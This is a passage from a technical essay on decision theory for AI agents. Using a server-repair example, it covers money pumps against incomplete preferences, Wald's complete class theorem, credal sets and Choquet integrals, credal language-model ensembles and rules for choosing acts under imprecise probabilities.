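This means a pump can leave the agent worse off, but can't force it to lose anything. When the agent is about to roll back, someone offers to swap the rollback for fix 1, and then to swap fix 1 for the rollback with the fee. The agent's preferences permit it to make both swaps, which would leave it with 44 when it could have had 45, but it is also free to refuse either one.

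Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which removes even the risk. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the free rollback refuses the one with the fee and applies fix 1. Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option and moves on to a later choice only if at least one result there is no worse than the option it gave up. Suppose the agent gave up A, and at the later choice the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, leaving only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every result at the later choice is then worse than A, so the agent would not have moved on to it.

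The assumption of foresight is necessary here. If fix 1 unexpectedly fails to install after the agent has given up the free rollback, the agent may have to choose between the rollback at 44 and leaving the server alone at 25. Both are worse than 45, so the agent has to break the policy.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which exploits a cautious agent. In the server case, the agent receives up to four offers, and accepting one ends the series. If it refuses all four, it gets the free rollback, worth 45.

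| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rollback with a fee of 1 | 44 |
| 2 | Rollback with a fee of 2 | 43 |
| 3 | Fix 1, free | 30 to 70 |
| 4 | Fix 1 with a fee of 1 | 29 to 69 |

At offer 4 the agent can't compare the fix with the free rollback, so it might take either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks getting the fix minus a fee, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the free fix. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to run such a risk with no possible advantage, so the agent would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it then chooses between 43 and the free fix, and again might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks getting 43 instead of 44, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to 44. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays a fee for a rollback it could have had free.

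Thornley's policy blocks this. An agent that has refused the free fix at offer 3 won't pay for the same fix at offer 4. It will end up with the free rollback, so refusing offer 3 is no longer a risk, and the agent no longer has that reason to pay at offer 1.

The dispute is over a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. Options the agent has turned down are therefore irrelevant. Gustafsson argues that agents who avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. But Separability is a claim about rationality, and a software designer can reject it by having the agent keep a list of the options it has refused and use that list when choosing. Two copies of the agent with the same beliefs and the same options may then choose differently because of their histories,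 which many designers would find acceptable.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a formal rule. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not worse, earlier on, than another plan that is acceptable now. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect the outcome. The proofs assume exact credences, so the gaps in the agent's preferences come from its utilities. The server agent's gaps come from its credences. This difference doesn't matter while the agent learns nothing between offers, but it can matter once the agent learns something. The philosopher Adam Elga's puzzle about two bets offered in sequence raises a similar problem for imprecise credences.

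John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Petersen's post that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent would also have been willing to pick something else. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water doesn't acquire a preference for hay by walking to it.

The server agent's case suggests that both are partly right. On one server, the agent may choose fix 1 over the free rollback, which has a utility of 45. That choice fits only credences of 0.45 or more in model 1. On another server with the same fault, it may choose a rollback with a utility of 44 over fix 1, which fits only credences of 0.44 or less. Together these choices have an expected utility of 100p + 44, where p is the probability of model 1. Rolling back the first server and applying fix 1 to the second would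 have given 100p + 45, whatever p is. To avoid this sure loss, the agent has to remember across both repairs what it turned down, and its choices then fit a single credence. So it avoids losses partly by behaving more like an SEU agent. But it never computes with a single credence, and its preferences didn't determine in advance which credence its behaviour would fit.

If an agent's preferences need not be complete, they may not need to satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory either. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist them too. The remaining requirements still impose a good deal of structure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists ask only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps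 without creating an inconsistency. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility and found that a convex set of expected-utility functions represents preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms.

### The complete class theorem

Thornley also reviewed the theorems that people cite as coherence theorems. Savage's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, since they show how a bettor can exploit someone whose credences violate the rules of probability, but they constrain only credences.

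The more incoherent a system's credences are, the more a bettor can take from it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a system whose forecast today differs from the forecast it expects, on average, to make after its next observation. Let D be the largest difference between the two forecasts in the probability of any event. Using contracts that each look fair to the system at the time, a bettor can guarantee winning up to D/(1 + D) of its wealth, or a fifth if D is 0.25. This is possible even if both forecasts are accurate, and perfectly coherent forecasts can still all be wrong.

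The strongest result for defenders of SEU is the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns policies, which are rules, possibly randomised, for choosing an act after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state of the world and higher in at least one. A policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior if no policy has higher expected utility under that prior.

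Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, with finitely many states and finite losses, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Conversely, a policy is undominated if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability.

With infinitely many states, undominated policies and Bayes-optimal policies match only under further conditions. For example, using the sample average to estimate the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve is undominated under squared error, but it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. It is only the limit of Bayes-optimal policies as their priors widen. Under certain regularity conditions, every undominated policy is a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, but some of these limits are dominated when the curve has several dimensions.

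The server case shows how the theorem works. Each act is a point (utility under model 1, utility under model 2). Fix 1 is at (100, 0), fix 2 at (0, 100) and the rollback at (45, 45). An agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the fixes, which has an expected utility of ½ · 100 + ½ · 0 = 50 under model 1 and also 50 under model 2. The coin toss therefore dominates the rollback, as does any random choice between the fixes that gives fix 1 a chance between 45 and 55 per cent.

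This argument counts against the careful engineer's preference for the rollback without assuming a credence. The random choices between the fixes form a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the agent can't reach any point beyond it. In the general proof, every undominated policy has a line like this, with everything the agent can achieve on one side and everything that would dominate the policy on the other. The slope of the line gives the prior, which here weights both models equally. At a credence of 0.5, every mixture of the fixes has an expected utility of 50.

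If the rollback were worth 55, nothing would dominate it, and it would be Bayes-optimal for any credence between 0.45 and 0.55. The theorem therefore permits the cautious option unless a coin toss between the other options has a higher expected value.

Another problem for an agent with gaps in its preferences is that it prefers a coin toss between the fixes to the rollback, yet prefers neither fix to the rollback. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Complete preferences avoid this conflict, which counts in favour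 of completeness even without a money pump.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not identify the right prior. Always applying fix 1 is undominated, and so is always applying fix 2. An agent that settles on the model that badly underestimates disasters, and refuses cheap protection, may also be Bayes-optimal for some prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) calls being undominated an "admittedly weak" standard. In *Complete Class*, a commenter discussing Demski (2018) gave the extreme case of someone who always forecasts a zero chance of heads. Nothing dominates this forecast, because no other forecast does as well if the coin always lands tails.

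Whether one policy dominates another also depends on which states the agent considers. Suppose the agent adds a third model, under which neither fix works but the rollback is still worth 45. The coin toss is worth 0 under that model, so it no longer dominates the rollback. With credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the three models, the rollback has the highest expected utility, at 45 compared with 40 for either fix. An engineer who distrusts the agent's models can therefore defend the rollback by pointing to a fault that the table omits.

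The theorem also assumes parts of expected utility theory: that the agent can compare all policies within each state, which is a form of completeness, and that it values a coin toss at the average of its results. Demski sketches a way to remove the second assumption by making the coin's result part of the state. But the server case then has four states, and in two of them the coin toss is worth 0 while the rollback is worth 45. Comparing the acts state by state no longer favours the toss, so the argument needs another premise about how to treat coins.

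The theorem also doesn't show that an agent should reason with a prior. As another comment on Demski's essay put it, the theorem provides a way to rationalise a choice after someone has made it rather than to generate one, and Demski basically agreed.

Two users of the forum LessWrong later argued over whether the theorem counts against imprecise credences. The defender of expected utility said the coherence theorems strongly favour one kind of rule, and saw no comparable support for any rule that uses sets of probabilities. The defender of imprecise credences replied that several such rules pass Wald's test anyway. One ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across the set. If the server agent may toss coins, this rule selects the fair toss, which is also Bayes-optimal at a credence of 0.5. The theorem doesn't pick out a prior, so an agent still needs some way to choose when its evidence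 doesn't determine one.

Defenders of expected utility have a good answer to the first point. A rule can pick an acceptable act from a full list and still have preferences that no single credence fits. In the server example, the lowest expected utility is 30 for either fix and 50 for the fair toss, so the cautious rule prefers the toss to either fix with a bonus of 1. But at any single credence, at least one of the fixes is worth at least 50, and so at least 51 with the bonus, which means an expected utility maximiser would choose that fix over the toss. If someone offers the agent these pairs one at a time, its choices will show that it isn't behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

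They came closer to agreeing on procedure. The defender of expected utility conceded that nobody should try to maintain one enormous probability distribution over outcomes, but thought the theorem still gave some reason to use coherent numbers where possible, as in diagnosing an illness. They still disagreed about guidance. One complained that taking imprecision seriously makes almost everything permissible. The other thought that if the evidence is that poor, it would be odd to change one's beliefs just to get clearer instructions. That reply is reasonable for someone asking what to believe, but a designer has to ship an agent that acts, and so will need a further rule for choosing among the permissible acts.

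### Exploitation as a practical problem

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that real AI systems will, in practice, end up maximising expected utility. Harris's *Summary* sets out his paper for general readers. Bales rejects all three of the argument's premises: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility lets people predict what it will do.

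The premise that violating expected utility makes an agent exploitable fails for the continuity axiom. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between A and C, with a high enough chance of A, to getting B for certain. A server agent violates this if it would never accept any risk of losing customer data for the sake of more uptime. It would give up a minute of uptime to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of data loss. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little safety each time. Bales calls this quasi-exploitability and sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to avoid it. Gustafsson likewise found only something close to a money pump for continuity.

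Competition punishes waste, which gives some reason to expect AI systems to avoid exploitation, but agents can survive competition while remaining exploitable. Many companies, for example, have boards that decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards survive because hardly anyone is able to exploit these circular preferences. Protection against purely hypothetical traders has no value, and an agent with it can still lose money to someone who knows more about the stock market. Protection also takes effort that could have gone into other abilities, and complete protection is computationally intractable. Bales concludes that AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation in the situations where they are likely to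 encounter it.

The premise about prediction fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and another $1 to swap it back, may not be exploitable, because they might value having an orange at noon and an apple at one o'clock. A utility function can even give a positive value to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agents maximise expected utility, and notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing what it wants, perhaps from how its developers trained it.

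Bales asks what AI systems will do, while a designer asks what they should do, so his results don't all apply to design in the same way. The gap in the argument for continuity remains, because the threat of a sure loss gives a designer no reason to require continuity. A designer may still want it, since under model uncertainty almost every act carries some tiny risk of data loss, and an agent that put avoiding this risk above everything else would do little besides reduce it.

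Making an agent immune to money pumps has drawbacks, so it is worth doing only where the immunity is useful. An agent that negotiates prices with thousands of strangers needs this protection far more than one that uses a log to repair servers.

The triviality problem is less serious for a designer than for a forecaster. Gustafsson holds that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise one could excuse any choice by relabelling its outcomes. A designer can enforce this by fixing the outcomes and their utilities in advance. If the original server table is fixed and those two models are the only ones considered, an agent that rolls back when it could toss a coin has made a mistake. But the designer also needs a credence in model 1 to say whether the agent should have applied fix 1 or fix 2, and neither the money pumps nor Wald's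 theorem supplies one.

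## Representing beliefs that are not exact

An agent that has no grounds for an exact credence still has to store some belief about the fault, and what it stores limits how it can choose later. For the server, with its two models, the main options are:

| Belief state | What the agent stores |
|---|---|
| One prior | credence 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2 |
| Credal set | every credence in model 1 from 0.3 to 0.7 |
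| Capacity | 0.3 for model 1, 0.3 for model 2, 1 for "one of the two" |
| Weighted set | every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, each with a weight |

### One prior or many

A single prior needs the least storage, since the agent keeps one number for each model. But it can't express having no view, because treating the possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how they are described, as with Savage's two-ball urn. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of ice in clouds, where assuming that every length of time the ice might stay up is equally likely makes some rates of fall more likely than others.

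A credal set is a set of probability functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed the idea, and the encyclopedia compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. The lower and upper probabilities of an event A are the lowest and highest that any member gives it:

P̲(A) = min p(A) and P̄(A) = max p(A), over all p in the set

The upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A. In the server case, models 1 and 2 each have a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.7.

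The set contains more information than these bounds. Any member that gives model 1 a credence of 0.3 gives model 2 a credence of 0.7, but an agent that stored only the two ranges would lose that connection.

A credal set can also come from exact evidence. Suppose a server has two disks, and good records show that each has a 0.1 chance of failing this year, but not whether they tend to fail together. The chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.1. An agent that wants one number might assume the failures are independent and get 0.01, which could be ten times too low.

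Levi distinguished an agent that has an exact credence but can't identify it from one whose evidence doesn't support any exact credence. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that in the second case even unlimited reflection may leave the probability imprecise, because reflection can't supply missing information. The server agent, by contrast, could find the fault by tracing its logs, so a designer should record whether further reasoning could narrow an agent's range.

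Credal sets have drawbacks. Finding an act's lowest expected utility means checking the extreme members of the set, and there may be many. Theorists also usually make the set convex, which means that it contains every average of its members, and this can add opinions that nobody held. Suppose one engineer gives each of two disks a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the failures are independent. In the average of their opinions, each disk has a 1/2 chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence implies.

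Sets are also harder to score. Under the −ln penalty, an agent with an exact credence expects to do best by reporting that credence. The encyclopedia cites a proof that no single-number score has this property for imprecise credences.

### Why 0.5 differs from a range of 0.3 to 0.7

An agent is considering two coins. Coin A has landed heads in half of many thousands of tosses. Coin B comes from a bag of bent coins, some of which land heads 20 per cent of the time and the rest 80 per cent. The agent knows only that the 80 per cent coins make up between one sixth and five sixths of the bag. Its credence in heads is 0.5 for coin A and ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 for coin B.

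Now both coins land heads three times in a row. The credence for coin A stays at 0.5, because three tosses hardly matter after thousands. But three heads are 64 times as likely from an 80 per cent coin as from a 20 per cent one. If the agent updates every member of its set by Bayes' rule, its range for coin B becomes about 0.76 to 0.80.

This doesn't yet show that the agent needs a set. An agent that assumed the bag was half and half would also start with a credence of exactly 0.5 for coin B, and the three heads would move it to 0.79. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, uses a case like this to argue that exact credences can already reflect how much an agent knows. Two credences of 0.5 can differ in resilience, which is how little they change in response to new evidence.

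An exact credence and a range can lead to different choices on a single bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if coin B lands heads, and the agent can buy or sell it for 0.45. At a credence of exactly 0.5, buying has an expected gain of 0.05, so an SEU agent buys. With the range, the expected gain is anywhere from −0.15 to 0.25 for buying and from −0.25 to 0.15 for selling, so the agent may reasonably decline both. An agent with an exact credence always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable. It also has no reason to prefer a bet on coin A to the same bet on coin B, the preference that Ellsberg's urn reveals. As the encyclopedia notes, resilience can justify that preference only if the agent gives it some role in its choices, which would depart from SEU as much as using a set would.

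The width of an agent's range of probabilities isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence it has. When two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range can be as wide as it would be with no witnesses.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

The economist David Schmeidler kept a single function, called a capacity, but dropped the requirement that probabilities add up. Wakker's *Continuous subjective expected utility* defines a capacity as a function that assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and never assigns an event a lower value than one of its parts. In the server case, suppose the capacity v assigns 0.3 to each model and 1 to the event that one of the two is correct. The two models' values add up to only 0.6, and the agent leaves the other 0.4 unassigned.

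Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, computes expected utility from a capacity with the Choquet integral. For an act a whose utilities are never negative, it is

C(a) = ∫₀^∞ v(u(a) ≥ t) dt

where v(u(a) ≥ t) is the capacity of the event that the act yields at least t. With two states, if the act is worth x in the better state s and y in the worse one, this reduces to

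C(a) = y + (x − y) · v(s)

The agent counts on y for certain and adds the possible improvement, weighted by the capacity of the state that would bring it.

For example, a repair worth 80 under model 1 and 20 under model 2 has a Choquet value of 20 + 60 × 0.3 = 38. An SEU agent with a credence of 0.3 in model 1 would assign it the same value. If the two payoffs are swapped, the Choquet value is still 38, but an SEU agent would need a credence of 0.7 in model 1 to match it. The weight on a model therefore depends on whether the act does better or worse under that model than under the other.

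In both cases, 38 is the lowest expected utility over the credal set from 0.3 to 0.7. The two calculations always give the same value if the capacity is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is always at least v(A) + v(B). A capacity can also represent optimism. If v assigns 0.6 to each model, the same repair is worth 56, which is the highest expected utility for credences from 0.4 to 0.6.

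Schmeidler's theory weakens the independence axiom of expected utility by requiring independence only among comonotonic acts. Acts are comonotonic if, whenever one of them has a better outcome in one state than in another, none of the others has a worse outcome there. Fix 1 and fix 2 aren't comonotonic, since each works where the other fails. Tossing a coin to choose between them is therefore a hedge, and has a Choquet value of 50, compared with 30 for either fix.

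With more than two states, a capacity can lose information. Suppose one repair record gives three possible faults probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A repair is worth 50 for the first fault, 0 for the second and 100 for the third. Its expected utility is 40 under both records and under every average of them. An agent that stores only the lower probability of each event has 0.5 for "the first or third fault" and 0.1 for the third, so it calculates a Choquet value of 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 = 30. This is below 40 because the 0.5 comes from the second record and the 0.1 from the first.

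Storing a capacity can take a lot of space. It needs a value for every event, so 20 possible faults require about a million values, while a single prior needs 20.

### Where a real system gets its set

An agent can build a credal set from data with a likelihood cut-off, keeping every value of an unknown chance that makes the data at least, say, a tenth as probable as the best-fitting value does. Suppose model 1 was right in 13 of 26 past failures. The best-fitting chance is then 0.5, and the cut-off keeps values from about 0.3 to 0.7. If model 1 was right in 130 of 260 failures, the range narrows to about 0.43 to 0.57. The range also depends on the cut-off, which the designer has to pick. With a hundredth instead of a tenth, the 26 failures give a range of about 0.23 to 0.77.

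The encyclopedia describes a related proposal in which an agent with a set of priors drops those that gave very little probability to what it later observed. Nobody has fully worked out the rule.

Another way is to train several networks and keep their separate predictions. Engineers usually average the predictions of such an ensemble, which hides disagreement. Five networks that each give a different answer a probability of 1 have the same average as five networks that each give all five answers a probability of 0.2. Treating the five predictions as a credal set preserves the difference. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, instead trains a single network to assign belief to sets of classes, which determines lower and upper probabilities.

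### Credal language models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, applied the ensemble method to three open language models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained five adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a network while its original weights stay frozen. They trained the adapters on resampled versions of the same data and varied their sizes, learning rates and random seeds.

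An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any of the five adapters gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that it can't rule out in this way. Suppose the adapters give "Paris" between 0.6 and 0.9, and none gives "Lyon" more than 0.35. The system then answers "Paris". If one adapter gave "Paris" 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.5, the system would return both.

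The rule needs no confidence threshold, but it is very cautious. Suppose one adapter gives "Paris" 0.45 and "Lyon" 0.2, and another gives them 0.52 and 0.47. Both rank "Paris" higher, but the system doesn't commit, because the lower bound for "Paris" (0.45) is less than the upper bound for "Lyon" (0.47). The rule compares only these bounds and ignores that they come from different adapters.

For multiple-choice questions, the system applies the rule to the first token of the answer. Free-text answers are harder because adapters may word the same answer differently. The system generates the likely completions, uses the adapters to group those that mean the same, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It also adds the total probability of all the completions it didn't generate to each group's upper bound, so an incomplete search makes it more cautious.

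On two multiple-choice science tests, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 per cent of questions and was right on 89 to 98 per cent of those. Its answer sets averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options. When Manchingal and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence, the observed accuracy fell inside the predicted interval in 24 of 30 groups.

The experimenters also replaced the supporting text with the wrong text. On one of the multiple-choice tests, this reduced commitment from 87–92 per cent of questions to 65–71 per cent. On CoQA, a set of free-text questions about a passage, it fell from 31–48 per cent to 4–8 per cent.

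Most of the gain on ordinary questions seems to come from having five adapters. When each Gemma-based method answered the 80 per cent of CoQA questions it ranked as most reliable, the credal method was right on 85.0 per cent, averaging the same adapters on 84.5 per cent, and the original model on 79.5 per cent. Keeping the adapters separate made more difference when the text was wrong. On TriviaQA, another free-text test, the credal score reached 0.88 at separating correct passages from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best score based on averaging reached 0.72. With Qwen, however, a measure of disagreement based on averaging did better than the credal score.

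The range shows how much the answer depends on training choices, which is only part of the uncertainty the evidence leaves open. All five adapters share one network, so they can agree on an error it already contains. As Manchingal and colleagues point out, five adapters also cover only a few of the plausible ways to train the model. Adding more can only widen the ranges, and each one takes more compute to run. Agreement also doesn't mean that a request is safe. With Gemma, the system committed on 97 per cent of harmful requests and 38 per cent of harmless ones, because all the adapters had learned to refuse the harmful ones.

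A credal set doesn't solve misspecification either, since a range over two wrong models is no better than an exact credence.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI, Hutter's idealised universal learner, has a gap in its beliefs for a different reason. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. After a history x, the missing probability is

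L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa)

where ν(x) is the probability of a history that begins with x, and the sum runs over everything that could come next.

Earlier work interpreted L(x) as the chance that the agent dies at that point. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. Suppose a hypothesis assigns 0.5 to "server up" and 0.3 to "server down", and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned. If the 0.2 is a chance of death, the designer has to assign a utility to the history ending there. If it is ignorance, it could belong to either observation in any proportion, so the credence in "server up" ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. In general, the credal set contains every probability function that gives each event at least the probability ν gives it. The Choquet integral is then the lowest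 expected utility over that set.

Their "perilous" environment has two actions. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count for 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the standard calculation, always choosing action 2 is worth

Σₜ 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ = 2/3

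because the reward at step t arrives only if the agent has survived t chances of ending. Action 1 is therefore better.

The ignorance interpretation can reverse this ranking. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of always choosing action 2 is higher than 2/3, because the environment has no reward of 0. The worst case after the predictions stop is therefore a reward of 1 at every later step. Let V be the value of always choosing action 2. Half the time the predictions stop and the agent assumes a future worth 1, and half the time it gets a reward worth 1 now and a future worth V/2. So V = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + V/2), which gives V = 4/3, more than action 1's value of 1. The result depends on the worst outcome the designer includes, and if 0 were a possible reward, the value would go back to 2/3.

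The ignorance interpretation has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, never negative, and possible to approximate from below, then the Choquet value can also be approximated from below. A program can then produce estimates that rise towards the true value, though it can't compute how close they are. Under the death interpretation, this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative. The practical gain is small so far, since the existing results on approximating AIXI mostly need only a weaker property. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

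### Are the edges of the set arbitrary?

A common objection to credal sets is that their boundaries are as arbitrary as a single exact probability. Carr presses it with a case from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, but choosing a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001 seems just as arbitrary. Walley more or less conceded the point, writing that a set meant to describe beliefs completely requires "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

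Carr considers three replies. A defender of sets of credences could say that many ranges are reasonable, but then many exact credences might be reasonable too. They could require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown, but then an agent could hardly ever be more confident of one thing than another. Or they could make the edges vague by giving the credences near the middle more weight than those near the ends.

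The third reply assigns weights to the priors in the set. If the agent uses these weights to average the priors, it ends up with a single prior, as Savage pointed out about second-order probabilities. Carr welcomes this result and takes the weights to be the agent's credences about which credences its evidence supports. On this view, an agent with unclear evidence should have an exact credence and be unsure whether it is the right one.

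The collapse happens only if the agent averages. According to the encyclopedia, an agent that used the weights in some other way would have a real alternative to SEU. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, for instance, add an index of how reliable each probability function is, and Lyon (2017) adds a best guess to the set. Averaging also requires exact weights, but the server agent has a range because it has no grounds for exact weights on its two repair records. If it put weights on the possible weights, it would need grounds for those too.

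The encyclopedia's answer to this regress is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the task requires, just as someone calculating the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. This is convincing for a designer, who wants a belief state that leads to good choices and doesn't need a perfect description of the evidence. Clifton adds in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that almost nobody would defend a chance of rain of 0.50496847. People who accept that such precision is unreasonable disagree only about how imprecise to be.

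The exact edges of a range of credences often matter less than an exact credence would. An SEU agent applies fix 1 at a credence of 0.51 and fix 2 at 0.49. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, moving either edge by 0.02 changes much less, since each fix is still better under some credences in the range. But if the range is 0.49 to 0.7, raising the lower edge to 0.51 settles a choice that was open, because fix 1 is then better throughout. The designer can find such cases by moving the edges slightly and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

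Carr makes the stronger objection that a set of credences discards information. Each credence is either in the set or out of it, so the agent can't represent some members as more plausible than others. In the likelihood example, the 26 failures were about ten times as probable if the chance was 0.5 as if it was 0.3, but a set containing both values doesn't record that difference. A designer who has that information should store it, even if the agent's decision rule doesn't average over it.

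The agent shouldn't widen its range of probabilities just to appear careful. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that it is always irrational to move from an exact credence to an imprecise one without new evidence, but that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise credence to an exact one. If they are right, an agent with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 may settle on 0.6 when it needs a number, but an agent with a well-supported 0.6 should not replace it with a range without new evidence.

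## Choosing an act when the credal set disagrees with itself

When an agent's credence in model 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the option with the highest expected utility for the broken server depends on which credence the agent uses. At 0.7, fix 1 has an expected utility of 70, the rollback 45 and fix 2 30. At 0.3, fix 1 has 30 and fix 2 has 70. Maximising expected utility requires a single credence, so the agent needs another rule.

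Every rule for choosing an act with a credal set gives up some part of subjective expected utility (SEU). Some rules give up completeness. They rule out acts that are clearly worse than others and let the agent choose any that remain. Others score each act, which always produces a ranking but usually violates the sure-thing principle. In the formulas below, K is the credal set and Eₚ(a) is the expected utility of act a under the probability function p.

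### Ruling out the clearly worse acts

Maximality permits an act unless some other act has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. In symbols, it permits a if

for every act b, there is a p in K with Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b)

E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, permits a only if

there is a p in K such that, for every act b, Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b)

So E-admissibility requires a single probability function on which no rival is better, while maximality accepts a different function for each rival.

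Maximality permits the rollback because it is better than fix 1 at a credence of 0.3 and better than fix 2 at 0.7. E-admissibility excludes it because at every credence at least one fix is worth 50 or more. Both rules permit either fix and exclude leaving the server alone.

A defender of E-admissibility can object to the rollback because, at every credence in the range, some fix is better. The careful engineer can reply that the agent has to choose a particular fix without knowing which is better, and for each fix the range contains credences at which the rollback is better. If the agent may choose between the fixes by tossing a coin, the toss is better than the rollback at every credence, so the two no longer disagree.

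A third rule, interval dominance, excludes an act only if its highest expected utility is below some other act's lowest. This is too weak, because it permits fix 1 with a pointless fee of 1, worth 29 to 69, even when fix 1 is available free at 30 to 70. The free fix is better by 1 at every credence, but the rule compares only the ends of the two ranges.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares such rules on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Three of the six available bets matter most:

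| Bet | Heads | Tails | Best when the chance of heads is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 4 | 0 | above 2/3 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | 4 | below 2/5 |
| Bet 3 | 3 | 2 | between 2/5 and 2/3 |

Someone who arbitrarily picks an exact chance and maximises expected utility could choose any of the three bets, and a small change in that chance can change which one they choose. E-admissibility permits all three. Maximality also permits a bet that pays 2.35 either way, even though no chance in the set gives it the highest expected utility.

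These rules are attractive because they exclude an act only for a reason that every member of the credal set supports. They don't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, though, because they permit either bet in each pair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Levi added two tie-breakers for E-admissible acts. The agent first keeps the acts that best preserve its E-admissible options, then picks the one with the highest minimum utility. In the server example, these tie-breakers don't help the careful engineer. E-admissibility removes the rollback before the agent compares minimum utilities, and the fixes all tie with a minimum of 0.

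### Scoring acts by their worst and best cases

The maxmin rule chooses the act with the highest value of

min Eₚ(a), over all p in K

That value is 45 for the rollback, 30 for either fix and 25 for leaving the server alone. The agent therefore chooses the rollback, even though that act is not the best one under any credence in its range.

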